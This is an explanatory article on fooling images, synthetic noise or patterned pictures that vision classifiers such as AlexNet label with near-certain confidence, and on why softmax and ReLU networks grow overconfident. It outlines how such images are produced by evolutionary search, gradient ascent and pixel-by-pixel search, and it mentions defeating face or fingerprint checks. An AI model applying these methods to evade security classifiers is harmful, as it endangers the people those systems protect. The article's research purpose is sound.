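# How people see noise images that vision classifiers label with high confidence

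## What does a classifier's confidence in an image mean?

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015) includes a small square of coloured specks that looks like static on an untuned television. AlexNet, a neural network that sorts photographs by what they show, labels this square a robin with more than 99% confidence. A computer search produced the image by starting from random pixels and keeping changes that raised AlexNet's score for "robin".

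Researchers call such a picture a fooling image, meaning a synthetic image that a classifier labels with high confidence but in which people see no object. Fooling images worry engineers because a pattern that a classifier accepts as a face or a fingerprint could get someone past a security system without bystanders noticing. They interest psychologists because some researchers use this kind of network as a model of human vision, and a model that labels static a robin seems a poor one. How much the robin label should matter to either group depends on what the 99% measures, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of "confidence".

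### Labels and training

An image classifier is a program that takes an image's pixel values and assigns the image one label from a fixed list. The classifiers in this field are neural networks, which perform a long series of simple arithmetic operations using a great many adjustable numbers called weights. An algorithm sets the weights during training. The network processes images that people have already labeled, and after each batch the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the correct labels score slightly higher.

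Two collections of labelled images, ImageNet and MNIST, recur in the studies. The version of ImageNet used has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. About 130 of the classes are dogs and cats, with separate classes for the Japanese spaniel and the Blenheim spaniel, and far fewer are cars. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 grey pixels, with ten labels from 0 to 9. Nguyen and colleagues used AlexNet for ImageNet and LeNet for MNIST. Their copy of AlexNet put the wrong label first on 42.6% of ImageNet test photographs, and LeNet misclassified 0.94% of MNIST test digits.

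Every image in both collections has a correct label on its collection's list, and neither list has a label for "nothing". Training on ImageNet therefore teaches a network to distinguish robins from bagels but not from static.

### From logits to percentages

The last layer of the network produces one raw score for each label. This score is the logit. It can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher one means that the image fits the label better by the network's arithmetic. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into positive shares that add up to one. For a list of *K* labels with logits *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the share of label *j* is

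$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

where *e* is about 2.718. The confidence of the classifier is the share of the winning label.

The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* works through a case with three labels. Suppose an image gets logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Raising *e* to each of these powers gives 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which add up to 13.09. Dividing each by the total gives 21%, 69% and 10%, so the network labels the image a chicken with 69% confidence.

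During training, the penalty for each image is the negative logarithm of the correct label's share. If the image shows a chicken, the penalty is 0.37; if it shows a dog, which got only 10%, the penalty is 2.30. Each correction raises the logit of the correct label and lowers each of the others in proportion to its share. The penalty keeps shrinking as the correct label's lead grows, so training favors a wider lead even when the classifier's answer is already right.

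With 1,000 labels, a single high logit can produce a confidence near 100%. If one label has a logit of 15 and the other 999 have logits of 0, the first contributes *e*¹⁵, or about 3,269,017, to the total, and each of the others contributes 1. The first label's confidence is then 3,269,017 divided by 3,270,016, or 99.97%. If its logit were 5, it would contribute only 148.4, and its confidence would be about 13%.

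| Number of labels | Winning logit | Every other logit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 0 | 99.97% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0 | 12.9% |
| 1,000 | −5 | −20 | 99.97% |
| 1,000 | −15 | −20 | 12.9% |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 94.3% |

The third and fourth rows repeat the first two with every logit lowered by 20, and neither percentage changes. Lowering every logit by the same amount divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, which cancels, so the percentages depend on the gaps between logits, not on their absolute values. They also depend on the number of labels. In the last row, a lead of 5 gives 94% among ten labels, compared with 13% among 1,000. To reach 99%, a label needs a lead of about 11.5 over 999 others with equal logits, but only about 6.8 over nine.

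### No share for "none of these"

Confidence therefore measures how well an image fits one label compared with the others. In the third row of the table, suppose that a logit of −5 for "robin" is low compared with the logits that photos of real robins get. The image then fits "robin" badly, but softmax still gives "robin" 99.97% because the image fits every other label far worse. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the poor fit doesn't lower the confidence.

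The overall level of a classifier's raw logits need not show how familiar an image is. The training penalty depends only on each class's share of the total probability, so it does not directly train the network to keep its logits low for unfamiliar images.

Adding a "none of these" option can greatly change a classifier's confidence. An exercise in *Softmax Regression* adds a "neither" option, with a fixed score of 0, to a choice between apples and oranges, and the same can be done with the 1,000 labels. In the first row, where the winning label scores 15, its confidence stays at 99.97%. In the third row, where the winning label scores −5, its confidence falls to 0.7% and "none of these" gets 99.3%. Standard ImageNet and MNIST classifiers have no such option. Nguyen and colleagues retrained their networks with an extra class for fooling images, which made the ImageNet network much harder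 to fool but did not protect the MNIST network.

Softmax can also make a network look unsure when it has strong evidence. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) describes a hypothetical cat-and-dog classifier given a photograph that contains one of each. Softmax gives each label 50%, which looks like doubt, but the network may have found strong evidence for both animals and might have given each 90% if it scored them separately. Similarly, in the longer list, two labels that score 15 while the rest score 0 get just under 50% each. The review also gives the example of a cactus picture, which the same classifier must label as a cat or a dog.

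Engineers call this limitation the closed-world assumption, the premise that every input belongs to one of the listed classes. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) attributes the problem to inputs that are far from all the training examples, as static is for a network trained on photographs. *Latent Cognizance* (2021) includes the assumption in its notation, where the softmax share is the probability of a label given the image and given that the image belongs to one of the trained classes. The robin square belongs to none of those classes, so its 99% is conditional on something false.

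Other designs relax the assumption that every input belongs to a known class. *Open Set Wireless Standard Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) classifies radio signals and replaces softmax with a separate score between 0 and 1 for each class. These scores need not add up to one, so all of them can be low, in which case the system reports an unknown signal. Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, keep softmax and add a check afterwards. They average the shares that a network gives to the correctly labelled images of a class, measure how far a new image's shares lie from that average, and return "not known" when the distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold for each class is the smallest distance at which the network has already made a mistake. This check can catch low-confidence answers, but it uses only the shares, so a fooling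 image with the same shares as an accepted photograph of a robin would also be accepted.

Confidence is still informative on ordinary photographs. When Nguyen and colleagues ran 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs through AlexNet, the median confidence was 86.7% where the label was right and 33.7% where it was wrong, though this doesn't guarantee that nine in ten labels given with 90% confidence are correct. The robin square is odd because AlexNet labels it with more confidence than the typical photograph it gets right.

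### Fooling images and perturbed images

Computer scientists use "adversarial image" for any picture built or altered to make a classifier go wrong. Fooling images are one kind. Another is the perturbed image, a real photograph or digit that someone alters, often slightly, until the classifier changes its label. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) describes a photograph of a daisy that a network labels a jaguar after an attack that can work by changing as little as 2% of the pixels, near the border of the picture.

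The network's answer for the daisy is an error in the ordinary sense, because the correct label is on its list and a person looking at the picture can supply it at once. The robin square has no correct label among the 1,000, so a network that must pick one will be wrong whether it picks "robin" or "bagel". Its high confidence is still open to criticism, and so is its choice of "robin" over the 999 other wrong labels, if that choice is arbitrary.

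Human observers also face different tasks with the two pictures. To guess the network's label for the daisy, they have to ignore what they plainly see, whereas in the static they struggle to find anything at all.

### Putting the same choice to people

A person who looks at static and reports seeing nothing may still have picked up some information from it. Psychologists test for this with forced choice, a task in which the person must pick one of the options shown and may not answer "I don't know". For example, an observer shown faint flashes of light may truthfully report seeing none of them, yet point to the right place far more often than chance when made to choose between the top and bottom of the display.

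For fooling images, the options are usually labels. One is the label the network gave, and the others are foils, which are wrong options the experimenter adds. The chance level is the agreement expected from someone choosing at random, which is one divided by the number of options. In Zhou and Firestone's experiments, chance was 50% when people saw the network's label and a single foil, and about 2% when they saw all 48 labels from a set of 48 images at once. In a version for static images, people saw one label and chose from eight pictures, so chance was 12.5%. A raw percentage means little without the chance level, because 20% agreement with the network is far below chance when there are two labels but almost ten times chance when there are 48.

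The choice of foil matters about as much. One of the images is a round golden blob that AlexNet labels "bagel". If the foil is "pinwheel", people can pick "bagel" from the colour alone, so a correct choice is weak evidence that they see anything bagel-like. Colour doesn't help much if the foil is "pretzel", AlexNet's second choice.

Forced choice also puts people in roughly the position that softmax puts the network in. As Zhou and Firestone observe, the machines too "simply pick the best label in their provided vocabulary". AlexNet's vocabulary has 1,000 labels, so its chance level in such a choice is 0.1%. A person may well think that both labels are absurd, but the button press does not record that, and the softmax share does not record a poor fit either. This makes the comparison fairer, but agreement then shows only which label fits better, not whether anyone would call the picture a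 robin without being asked to choose.

### An untested claim about human eyes

The abstract of the 2015 paper describes its images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". The phrase did a lot to make the images famous, because a classifier looks badly flawed if it is certain about static that people can't recognise. But Nguyen and colleagues report no experiment in which people tried to recognise the images, so the claim rests on the researchers' own inspection.

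They are more careful in the body of the paper than in the abstract. They allow that someone who already knows the label might make out features of the object in some of the static images, but they hold that someone without that hint would not recognise it. They concede more about their more regular, patterned images. The one labelled "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, the "starfish" has the orange of the animal and the blue of water, and many others begin to make sense once the viewer knows the label.

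"Unrecognizable" can therefore mean that people cannot name the object unprompted, or that they cannot match the picture to the network's label when shown it. An image could easily meet one of these definitions and not the other. Zhou and Firestone noted that, four years after the phrase appeared, surprisingly little work had tested whether people really cannot recognize such images. If observers shown the robin square choose "robin" no more often than chance, the network is responding to something people cannot use. If they choose it reliably, they can see at least part of what produces the network's 99% confidence, and the high confidence is stranger than the choice of label.

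## How are noise images that classifiers label with near-certainty made?

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to produce recognisable pictures. On the website Picbreeder, visitors pick the computer-made images they like, and the site breeds new images from those. Some of the results look like objects, and when the researchers ran examples through an ImageNet network, its top label was often related to the name the breeder had given the picture. So they replaced the visitors with a classifier and selected images by its scores. The scores often rose to nearly 100%, but most of the images did not look like the objects on their labels.

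### Keeping the best image for each label

An evolutionary algorithm can make these images by copying images from a pool, altering the copies at random and keeping the ones that score best. An image's score for a label is the classifier's confidence in that label. A standard evolutionary algorithm pursues one goal at a time, so it would need 1,000 separate searches to cover ImageNet's labels. The researchers instead used MAP-Elites. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) presents it as a way to find the best solution at every point of a space that the user defines. For the fooling images, that space is the list of labels, and the algorithm stores the best image found so far for each one.

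The algorithm stores the highest-scoring image found so far for each label. At each step, it picks a stored image, makes a mutated copy and runs the copy through the classifier. The copy replaces the stored image for any label on which it scores higher. Suppose the stored image for "robin" scores 40% on that label, and the one for "goldfinch" scores 9% on its own. If a mutated copy of the robin image scores 45% for "robin", it replaces the robin image. If the copy instead scores 30% for "robin" and 12% for "goldfinch", it replaces only the goldfinch image.

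Because a design can spread from one label to another in this way, related labels often ended up with similar images. In one run, one type of image scored well for three kinds of lizard, and another for three kinds of small, fluffy dog. Other runs produced different designs for the same labels, so AlexNet gives each of these labels to many unrelated patterns. The search uses only the classifier's scores, so someone who can submit images and see the scores could run it without knowing the network's weights.

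### Direct and indirect encoding

What a mutation does to an image depends on how the computer stores it, which Nguyen and colleagues call the encoding. They tried two.

Direct encoding stores the value of every pixel. An image for LeNet is a list of 784 grey values, and an image for AlexNet is a list of 196,608 numbers, three for the colour of each pixel in a 256 by 256 square. The search starts from random values and changes each number independently. Each round of making and scoring new images is called a generation. At first every number has a 10% chance of changing, and this rate halves every 1,000 generations. A new AlexNet image therefore differs from its parent in almost 20,000 numbers at the start of the search, and in fewer than one on average after generation 15,000. The procedure does not make neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the images still look like static.

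Indirect encoding stores a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), that draws the image. The CPPN takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position, *x* and *y*, and returns the pixel's colour. Running it at every position produces the whole image. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) points out that each CPPN draws only one image, unlike a modern image generator.

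The nodes of a CPPN apply simple functions that give the image its regular look. A bell curve applied to *x* produces mirror symmetry because it has the same value at equal distances to the left and right of the centre. A sine wave applied to *y* produces a pattern that repeats from top to bottom. Mutations change the weights, connections and functions, so one mutation can alter the whole image. The search begins with very small CPPNs and adds nodes over time, so it produces simple patterns before complicated ones.

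### Digits were easy, photographs harder

With direct encoding, every run produced unrecognisable images for all ten digits in under 50 generations, and LeNet classified each image with at least 99.99% confidence. Indirectly encoded images reached 99.99% after only a few generations. By generation 200, the median confidence was 99.99% with either encoding.

The directly encoded images look nothing like handwritten digits. The indirectly encoded ones don't look like digits either, but their patterns are related to their labels. Over 50 runs, images that LeNet labelled 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and those it labelled 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. The patterns for 3 and 8 often resembled each other, perhaps because a 3 joined to its mirror image makes an 8.

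Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because MNIST is small, which might have let the network fit chance details of its training images. They therefore also tested AlexNet, which had trained on over twenty times as many images. They made this test slightly stricter by averaging AlexNet's confidence over ten crops of each image (the centre, the four corners, and a mirrored copy of each), so a pattern had to fool the network in more than one exact position.

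Static did much worse on AlexNet. After 20,000 generations, the directly encoded images had a median confidence of 21.59%, and the search reached 99% for only 45 of the 1,000 labels. The robin square is one of those 45. The patterned images made by indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, and many scored 99.99% or more. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives AlexNet's median confidence on real validation photographs as 60.3%, counting both right and wrong answers.

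Even with indirect encoding, it was hard to produce images that AlexNet labeled as dogs or cats with high confidence. The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that AlexNet trained on so many pictures of these animals that it overfit them less. The other is that an image that scores high for "Japanese spaniel" is likely to score high for "Blenheim spaniel" too, and softmax then splits the confidence between the two labels. They did not test which explanation is right, and both may be.

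### How rare is confident static?

For more than 95% of the ImageNet labels, the 2015 search found no static image that AlexNet labelled with 99% confidence. The squares that made the paper famous are from the cases where the search succeeded. Zhou and Firestone later showed their subjects only eight static images, so what people can do with those eight may not hold for the static that a search would find for the other labels.

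The rarity depends on how extensive the search is. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) rebuilt both searches and ran them on AlexNet, first at the original settings and then with a larger pool of images and 50,000 generations. For static, the larger search raised the number of images tried per label from 8,000 to 50,000.

| Encoding | Median, Nguyen and colleagues | Median, Gupta and colleagues, original settings | Median, Gupta and colleagues, longer search |
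|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 21.59% | 25.89% | 99.91% |
| Indirect | 88.11% | 90.81% | 99.15% |

The re-run at the original settings came close to the 2015 figures, which is some evidence that the new code works like the old. The longer search removed the gap between the encodings. Static that AlexNet labels with high confidence evidently exists for nearly every label, though it was hard to find in 2015.

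Gupta and colleagues also tried a much simpler method. It starts from a black image, picks one pixel and one of its three colour values at random, tries a new value, and keeps the change only if confidence in the chosen label rises. After 50,000 tries per label, AlexNet's median confidence was 96.85%, and the method had changed only 2.35% of the pixels. It failed for about one label in ten. The images are scattered specks on black, so an image can get a confident label without being full of noise. Newer networks also gave them confident labels.

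Psychologists can therefore make their own images as well as using the 2015 pictures. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) generated static images for AlexNet and for a later network, ResNet-18, then showed them to people.

### Following the gradient

Evolution works by trial and error. Gradient ascent, the third method that Nguyen and colleagues used, calculates which way to change each pixel. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. If *x* is the image and *p*ₖ(*x*) is the share that softmax gives to the chosen label *k*, each step is

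$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \eta \, \nabla_x \, p_k(x)$$

The gradient, ∇ₓ *p*ₖ(*x*), gives how much the share would rise or fall for a small change in each pixel value, and η (eta) sets the size of the step. Each step changes every pixel at once, in the direction that raises the share. Unlike the evolutionary search, this calculation uses the network's weights.

The gradient technique comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which used it to picture what a network had learned about each class. The images contained dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, but the paper did not report the network's confidence in them. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the work to measure that confidence. They started with the average of the ImageNet photographs, added a little random noise, and followed the gradient until AlexNet's confidence reached 99.99%. They describe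 the results as mostly unrecognisable and different in kind from both sorts of evolved image.

Gradient ascent with no other constraint tends to give fine, grainy patterns in which the colour changes abruptly from one pixel to the next. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) reports the same grain when pixels are optimised directly. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) describes the usual remedies, such as blurring the image at each step or penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. These are forms of regularisation, which adds a preference for some kinds of image over others. They also suppress real detail such as edges.

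Regularisation, which adds preferences about how an image should look, made the AlexNet images easier to recognise as objects, but AlexNet gave its highest scores to images made without it. When Nguyen and colleagues shrank the pixel values slightly towards the average at every step, mean confidence was 98.59%. With stronger blurring, some of the pictures became clearer, but many labels never reached 99%.

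*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a one-step alternative to a long search. The method takes an image of pure random noise and moves it one step along the gradient for the desired label. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, a single attempt worked 75.3% of the time, averaged over the classes. The rate was 100% for frogs and trucks and 24.7% for airplanes. After a failure, one can draw new noise and try again.

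Random noise often gets a confident label without being altered. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 random images to a network trained on MNIST, it gave some digit a probability above 50% in 98.35% of cases, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those cases. It labelled 45.3% of those images 5 and none of them 8. Searching for an image, instead of generating one at random, gives researchers control over the label.

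They concluded that the evolutionary algorithms were "overkill (or perhaps only needed on ImageNet)". The qualification is fair, because their tests used ten labels and counted 50% confidence as success, and the results might have been worse with 1,000 labels. On small datasets, reaching confidence near 100% takes only a little longer. In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018), 100 gradient steps from random noise produced unrecognisable images that MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks labelled with confidence at or near 100%. Some images still showed hints of the class. One network's 3, 4 and 7 were almost legible, and some images for "ship" had extra blue near the corners.

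Goodfellow and colleagues also claimed that the rich geometry of the patterned images comes from the search procedure and that networks don't require it. Later evidence supports this. AlexNet gives labels with 99% confidence or more to static, specks on black, grainy gradient images and symmetrical patterns, so the overall look of a fooling image depends more on how it was made than on the network. The details can still reflect the network, as with the vertical bars in the images labelled 1.

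### Repeated parts

Many of the indirectly encoded images repeat one element many times. CPPNs tend to produce repetition whatever the goal, so Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the extra copies raised the network's confidence. They removed some by hand and ran the images through the network again. In many images, confidence fell slightly.

They took this as a sign that networks learn small and medium-sized features of objects more than their global structure. Real photographs rarely show many pairs of fox ears or endless remote-control buttons. They argued that a network that had learned how a whole fox or remote control is put together should lower its score when the parts multiply, but AlexNet's score went up.

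The test supports a narrower conclusion, that extra copies of a part can add to a classifier's confidence in a label. The small drops in confidence suggest that the remaining copies accounted for most of it. The test does not show what happens when the right parts are in the wrong places, which would be a more direct test of global structure. The researchers also chose by hand what to remove, and the paper refers to "many images" without giving a count.

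An emphasis on parts would help explain why some of the pictures make sense once a viewer knows the label. The search only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the other 999, so it can leave out the rest of the object. The image for "remote control" has a grid of buttons and doesn't need a case around them. Nguyen and colleagues printed some images beside training photographs of the same class to show the likeness. They list a chain-link fence, a computer keyboard, a digital clock, a strawberry and a monarch butterfly among the recognisable ones. These images are all indirectly encoded.

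### Trying the images on other networks

A fooling image transfers if a second network gives it the same label as the network it was made on. An image that depended on the exact weights of one network would be unlikely to transfer. To measure transfer, Nguyen and colleagues trained two ImageNet networks of identical design on the same photographs, starting from different random weights. They evolved 1,000 indirectly encoded images on each network and tested them on the other.

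On average, the two networks gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images, far above the 0.1% expected by chance, so they had learned many of the same features. But they gave the same label with at least 99% confidence to only 6.1% of the images. Where the labels matched, the network that had guided the search was nearly always more confident.

Two MNIST networks gave the same label to 46.0% of the images, and 27.3% got the same label with at least 99% confidence from both. Images for the digits 9, 6 and 2 transferred best, and separate runs had produced similar designs for each of those digits.

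Labels matched less often between networks of different designs. AlexNet gave 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, the same label as GoogLeNet did. GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's label on 17.3% of the images evolved on AlexNet. Both rates are around 200 times chance.

The images can also keep their labels when classified through a phone's camera. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the researchers demonstrated this with an app in their conference talk. A live demonstration gives no success rate, but it suggests that some of the patterns still produce the same labels after small changes in pixel values.

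Nguyen and colleagues report transfer figures only for indirectly encoded images, not for static, so their results don't show whether a second network would also label the robin square a robin.

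## Why is a classifier so sure about an image unlike anything it was trained on?

AlexNet put nearly all its confidence on one label when shown unrecognisable images, although Nguyen and colleagues note that it could have spread low confidence over all its labels. Softmax allows this because it only compares logits, but that doesn't explain why one logit is so much larger than the other 999 when the image is noise. The explanation may lie partly in how a network's logits behave far from its training images, and partly in the patterns the network learned from those images, some of which people don't use.

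### Labels cover the whole space of images

AlexNet is a discriminative model, which means it learns only p(label | image), the probability of each label given an image. It has to divide every possible image among its labels, including images unlike any in its training set. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible 28 by 28 images with 256 shades of grey. LeNet's 60,000 training digits show where the borders between labels should run only in the tiny part of the space of such images near the digits, but the borders extend through the rest of it.

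Suppose a program learns to tell apples from melons by weight. The apples it trains on all weigh less than 300 grams and the melons weigh between 1 and 5 kilograms, so it puts the border at about 600 grams. A 50-kilogram sack of cement is on the melon side, much farther from the border than any of the melons. If the program's confidence rises with distance from the border, it will label the cement a melon with more confidence than it labels the actual melons.

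Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis is that fooling images lie far from the training images but deep inside the region the classifier assigns to a label. They place perturbed images just across a border from the original photographs. Since tiny changes can switch a label, the search for fooling images could have produced almost the same image for every label. It produced varied images instead, as one would expect if each region has room for many unrelated patterns.

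A generative model, in the sense used here, also learns p(image), which is how probable an image is in the first place. The two quantities combine as

$$p(\text{label}, \text{image}) = p(\text{label} \mid \text{image}) \times p(\text{image})$$

A generative version of the fruit program would learn that fruit almost never weighs 50 kilograms. It might still label the sack a melon with near-100% probability, because a 50-kilogram apple is even less likely, but the tiny probability of the weight would be a reason to discount the label. Nguyen and colleagues expected generative models to be harder to fool, but they could not test this because the generative models of 2015 did not scale to ImageNet.

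The size of a region explains why static gets some label, but not why it gets 99% confidence. High confidence also requires the gap between the winning logit and the others to keep growing as an image moves away from the border, but the logits could level off instead.

### Scaling an image until the network is certain

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, for a large family of networks, confidence approaches 100% along almost any straight line leading away from the data. These networks are built from ReLUs (rectified linear units), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Nguyen and colleagues' version of LeNet uses ReLUs.

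The proof begins with the fact that such a network is piecewise linear. For any one image, each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. Among all the images for which the same ReLUs are active, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so the logit of label *k* is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

$$f_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

Here *x* is the list of pixel values, *v*ₖ is a list of weights and *a*ₖ is the constant. A different set of active ReLUs gives different weights and constants. So the network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided pieces and applies one linear formula in each.

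Multiplying every pixel value by a growing factor α moves the input outwards along a straight line, from piece to piece. Each piece is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the input can't leave a piece and later return. Since there are finitely many pieces, the input must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In that last piece, the weights and constants no longer change. The gap between the logits of labels *k* and *j* is

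$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

As α increases, the constants stay the same while the other terms grow in proportion to α. The score of the label with the largest *v*ₖ · *x* therefore exceeds every other score by a growing margin, and that label's softmax probability tends to 1.

With two labels, suppose the constants cancel and the gap is 0.5α. The leading label's confidence is then 1/(1 + *e*^(−0.5α)).

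| Scaling factor α | Logit gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 92.4% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 20 | 10 | 99.995% |

The input at α = 10 has the same pattern as the one at α = 1, with every value ten times as large. It contains no better evidence for the label, yet confidence rises from a weak preference to near-certainty. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfident networks, only raises the α at which this happens. If the constant is 10, confidence reaches 99.3% at α = 100.

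The theorem needs two mild conditions. First, no two labels may have identical weights in the last piece. Hein and colleagues consider such a match hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Second, only one label may have the largest *v*ₖ · *x* for the starting input, which is true of almost every input. The theorem also covers networks with convolutional layers, skip connections and the usual forms of pooling, because these keep the network piecewise linear.

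*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to cases where only some of a network's inputs grow. Its network receives a brain-scan volume and a time, and scaling the time alone drives the network's confidence towards 100%. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, caution that results about ReLUs don't automatically carry over to smoother units. They measured a network of GELUs and found that its output diverged on both sides, even though a GELU approaches a straight line on one side and zero on the other. This measurement describes how the output extrapolates and doesn't extend the proof about confidence.

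Some classifiers do become unsure far from their training data. Hein and colleagues prove this for radial basis function (RBF) networks, in which each training image adds to the logits by an amount that shrinks rapidly with its distance from the new image. Far from every training image, all the logits are close to zero, so softmax gives each of ten labels a probability of about 10%. An RBF network trained in the usual way is discriminative, meaning it learns only p(label | image), yet it can be unsure about static. Nguyen and colleagues' contrast between discriminative and generative models is therefore incomplete. Hein and colleagues also thought generative models were a less promising remedy, because others had found that some give high probability to images outside their training data.

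### Real pixels have a limit

The theorem applies only when inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. On the usual scale they run from 0 for none of a colour to 1 for the maximum, so an input scaled up far enough is no longer an image. The robin square is a valid image, so the theorem alone doesn't explain AlexNet's confidence in it. Hein and colleagues note the same limitation for images in general.

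They also tested four networks, each trained on a different collection of small images. These collections included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. For each network, they found the smallest factor by which random noise had to be multiplied for the network to be 99.9% confident. They then clipped the scaled noise back into the valid range and counted how often confidence was above 95%. In separate tests, they measured average confidence in blurred noise before and after a gradient search that could change each pixel value by up to 0.3.

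| Training images | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Clipped noise above 95% confidence | Mean confidence, blurred noise | Mean confidence after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 61.4% | 100.0% |

The clipped images are valid, and the networks were still confident about nearly all of them. The proof doesn't guarantee this experimental result, because clipping bends the straight line the proof depends on. At a factor of 8.1, clipping also turns most of the noise image white, because any value above about 0.12 ends up at the maximum.

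Average confidence was lower for blurred noise than for real test images. For CIFAR-10, the averages were 82.5% and 94.9%. So noise doesn't automatically make these networks certain, but a search starting from noise can find an image within the valid range that does.

A search can succeed within the limits on pixel values partly because an image has so many values. If a logit were a purely linear function of the 196,608 colour values in a 256 by 256 image, with weights that average 0.01 in size, shifting every value by 0.01 in the direction that helps would raise the logit by 196,608 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 19.7. A lead of about 11.5 is enough for 99% confidence among 1,000 labels. Nguyen and colleagues cite Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy for this explanation, in which near-linear behaviour and many inputs together create large regions of high confidence. This explanation requires the network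 to be roughly linear only over short distances, so the limit on pixel values is much less of an obstacle.

A network doesn't have to be piecewise linear to be fooled, either. Gupta and colleagues ran the static search on a vision transformer, whose layers are not piecewise linear, and its median confidence was 95.08% at the original 2015 settings. The theorem proves that a very common design must be overconfident for some inputs, but it doesn't establish how much of that overconfidence occurs on images that a screen could display.

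### Patterns that predict labels but that people don't use

Large regions and growing logits also don't explain which label a network chooses. If the borders far from the data were more or less random, two separately trained networks would seldom agree on the label for an evolved pattern. Nguyen and colleagues found far more agreement in their transfer tests than chance borders would produce, so the networks must share something they learned from their training photographs.

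In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) suggest what networks might share, though they developed their explanation for perturbed images. Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label. If a faint texture goes with "cat" across the data, the network will use it, just as it would use a tail or a pair of ears.

They define a feature as any number that one can compute from an image, such as a measure of how furry it looks. For two classes, written as *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

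$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over the data. A useful feature is robust if this average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the most damaging small change allowed to each image. Otherwise, the useful feature is non-robust. For example, suppose one feature averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, another averages +0.05 and −0.05, and the allowed change can shift either by 0.1. The change hardly affects the first feature but reverses the sign of the second. Together, many weak features like the second could still predict the label well, but an attacker could reverse them all with a change too small for people to notice.

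To test whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they altered an image of a dog slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", although a person would still plainly see a dog. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network only on the altered images, and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. They chose each wrong label at random in one version, and gave all images of a class the same wrong label in another.

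| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, one fixed wrong label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row gives the strongest evidence. If every dog in the training set is labelled "horse", a network that learns from the visible animals will label real dogs as horses and get nearly everything wrong. The new network instead labelled 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 10% by chance. It must have learned patterns from the small alterations that are also present in real photographs.

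The same account explains why images perturbed to fool one network often fool others. Networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same non-robust features, so an alteration that reverses those features in one network will often reverse them in another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered images. The designs that learned most from them were also the ones most often fooled by images perturbed for the original network.

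### Objections to the mislabelling experiment

The journal *Distill* published several critical replies in 2019. In one, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh suspected that the alterations might carry faint traces of features that people do use. He trained a simple classifier on the randomly labelled CIFAR-10 set using only ten features that small changes can't reverse. It reached 23.5% accuracy on real photographs, so part of the 63.3% probably comes from such traces. On the set with fixed wrong labels, the same method gave 6.81%, which is below chance. Goh accepted that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7% reached with that set, which is therefore the safer number to rely on.

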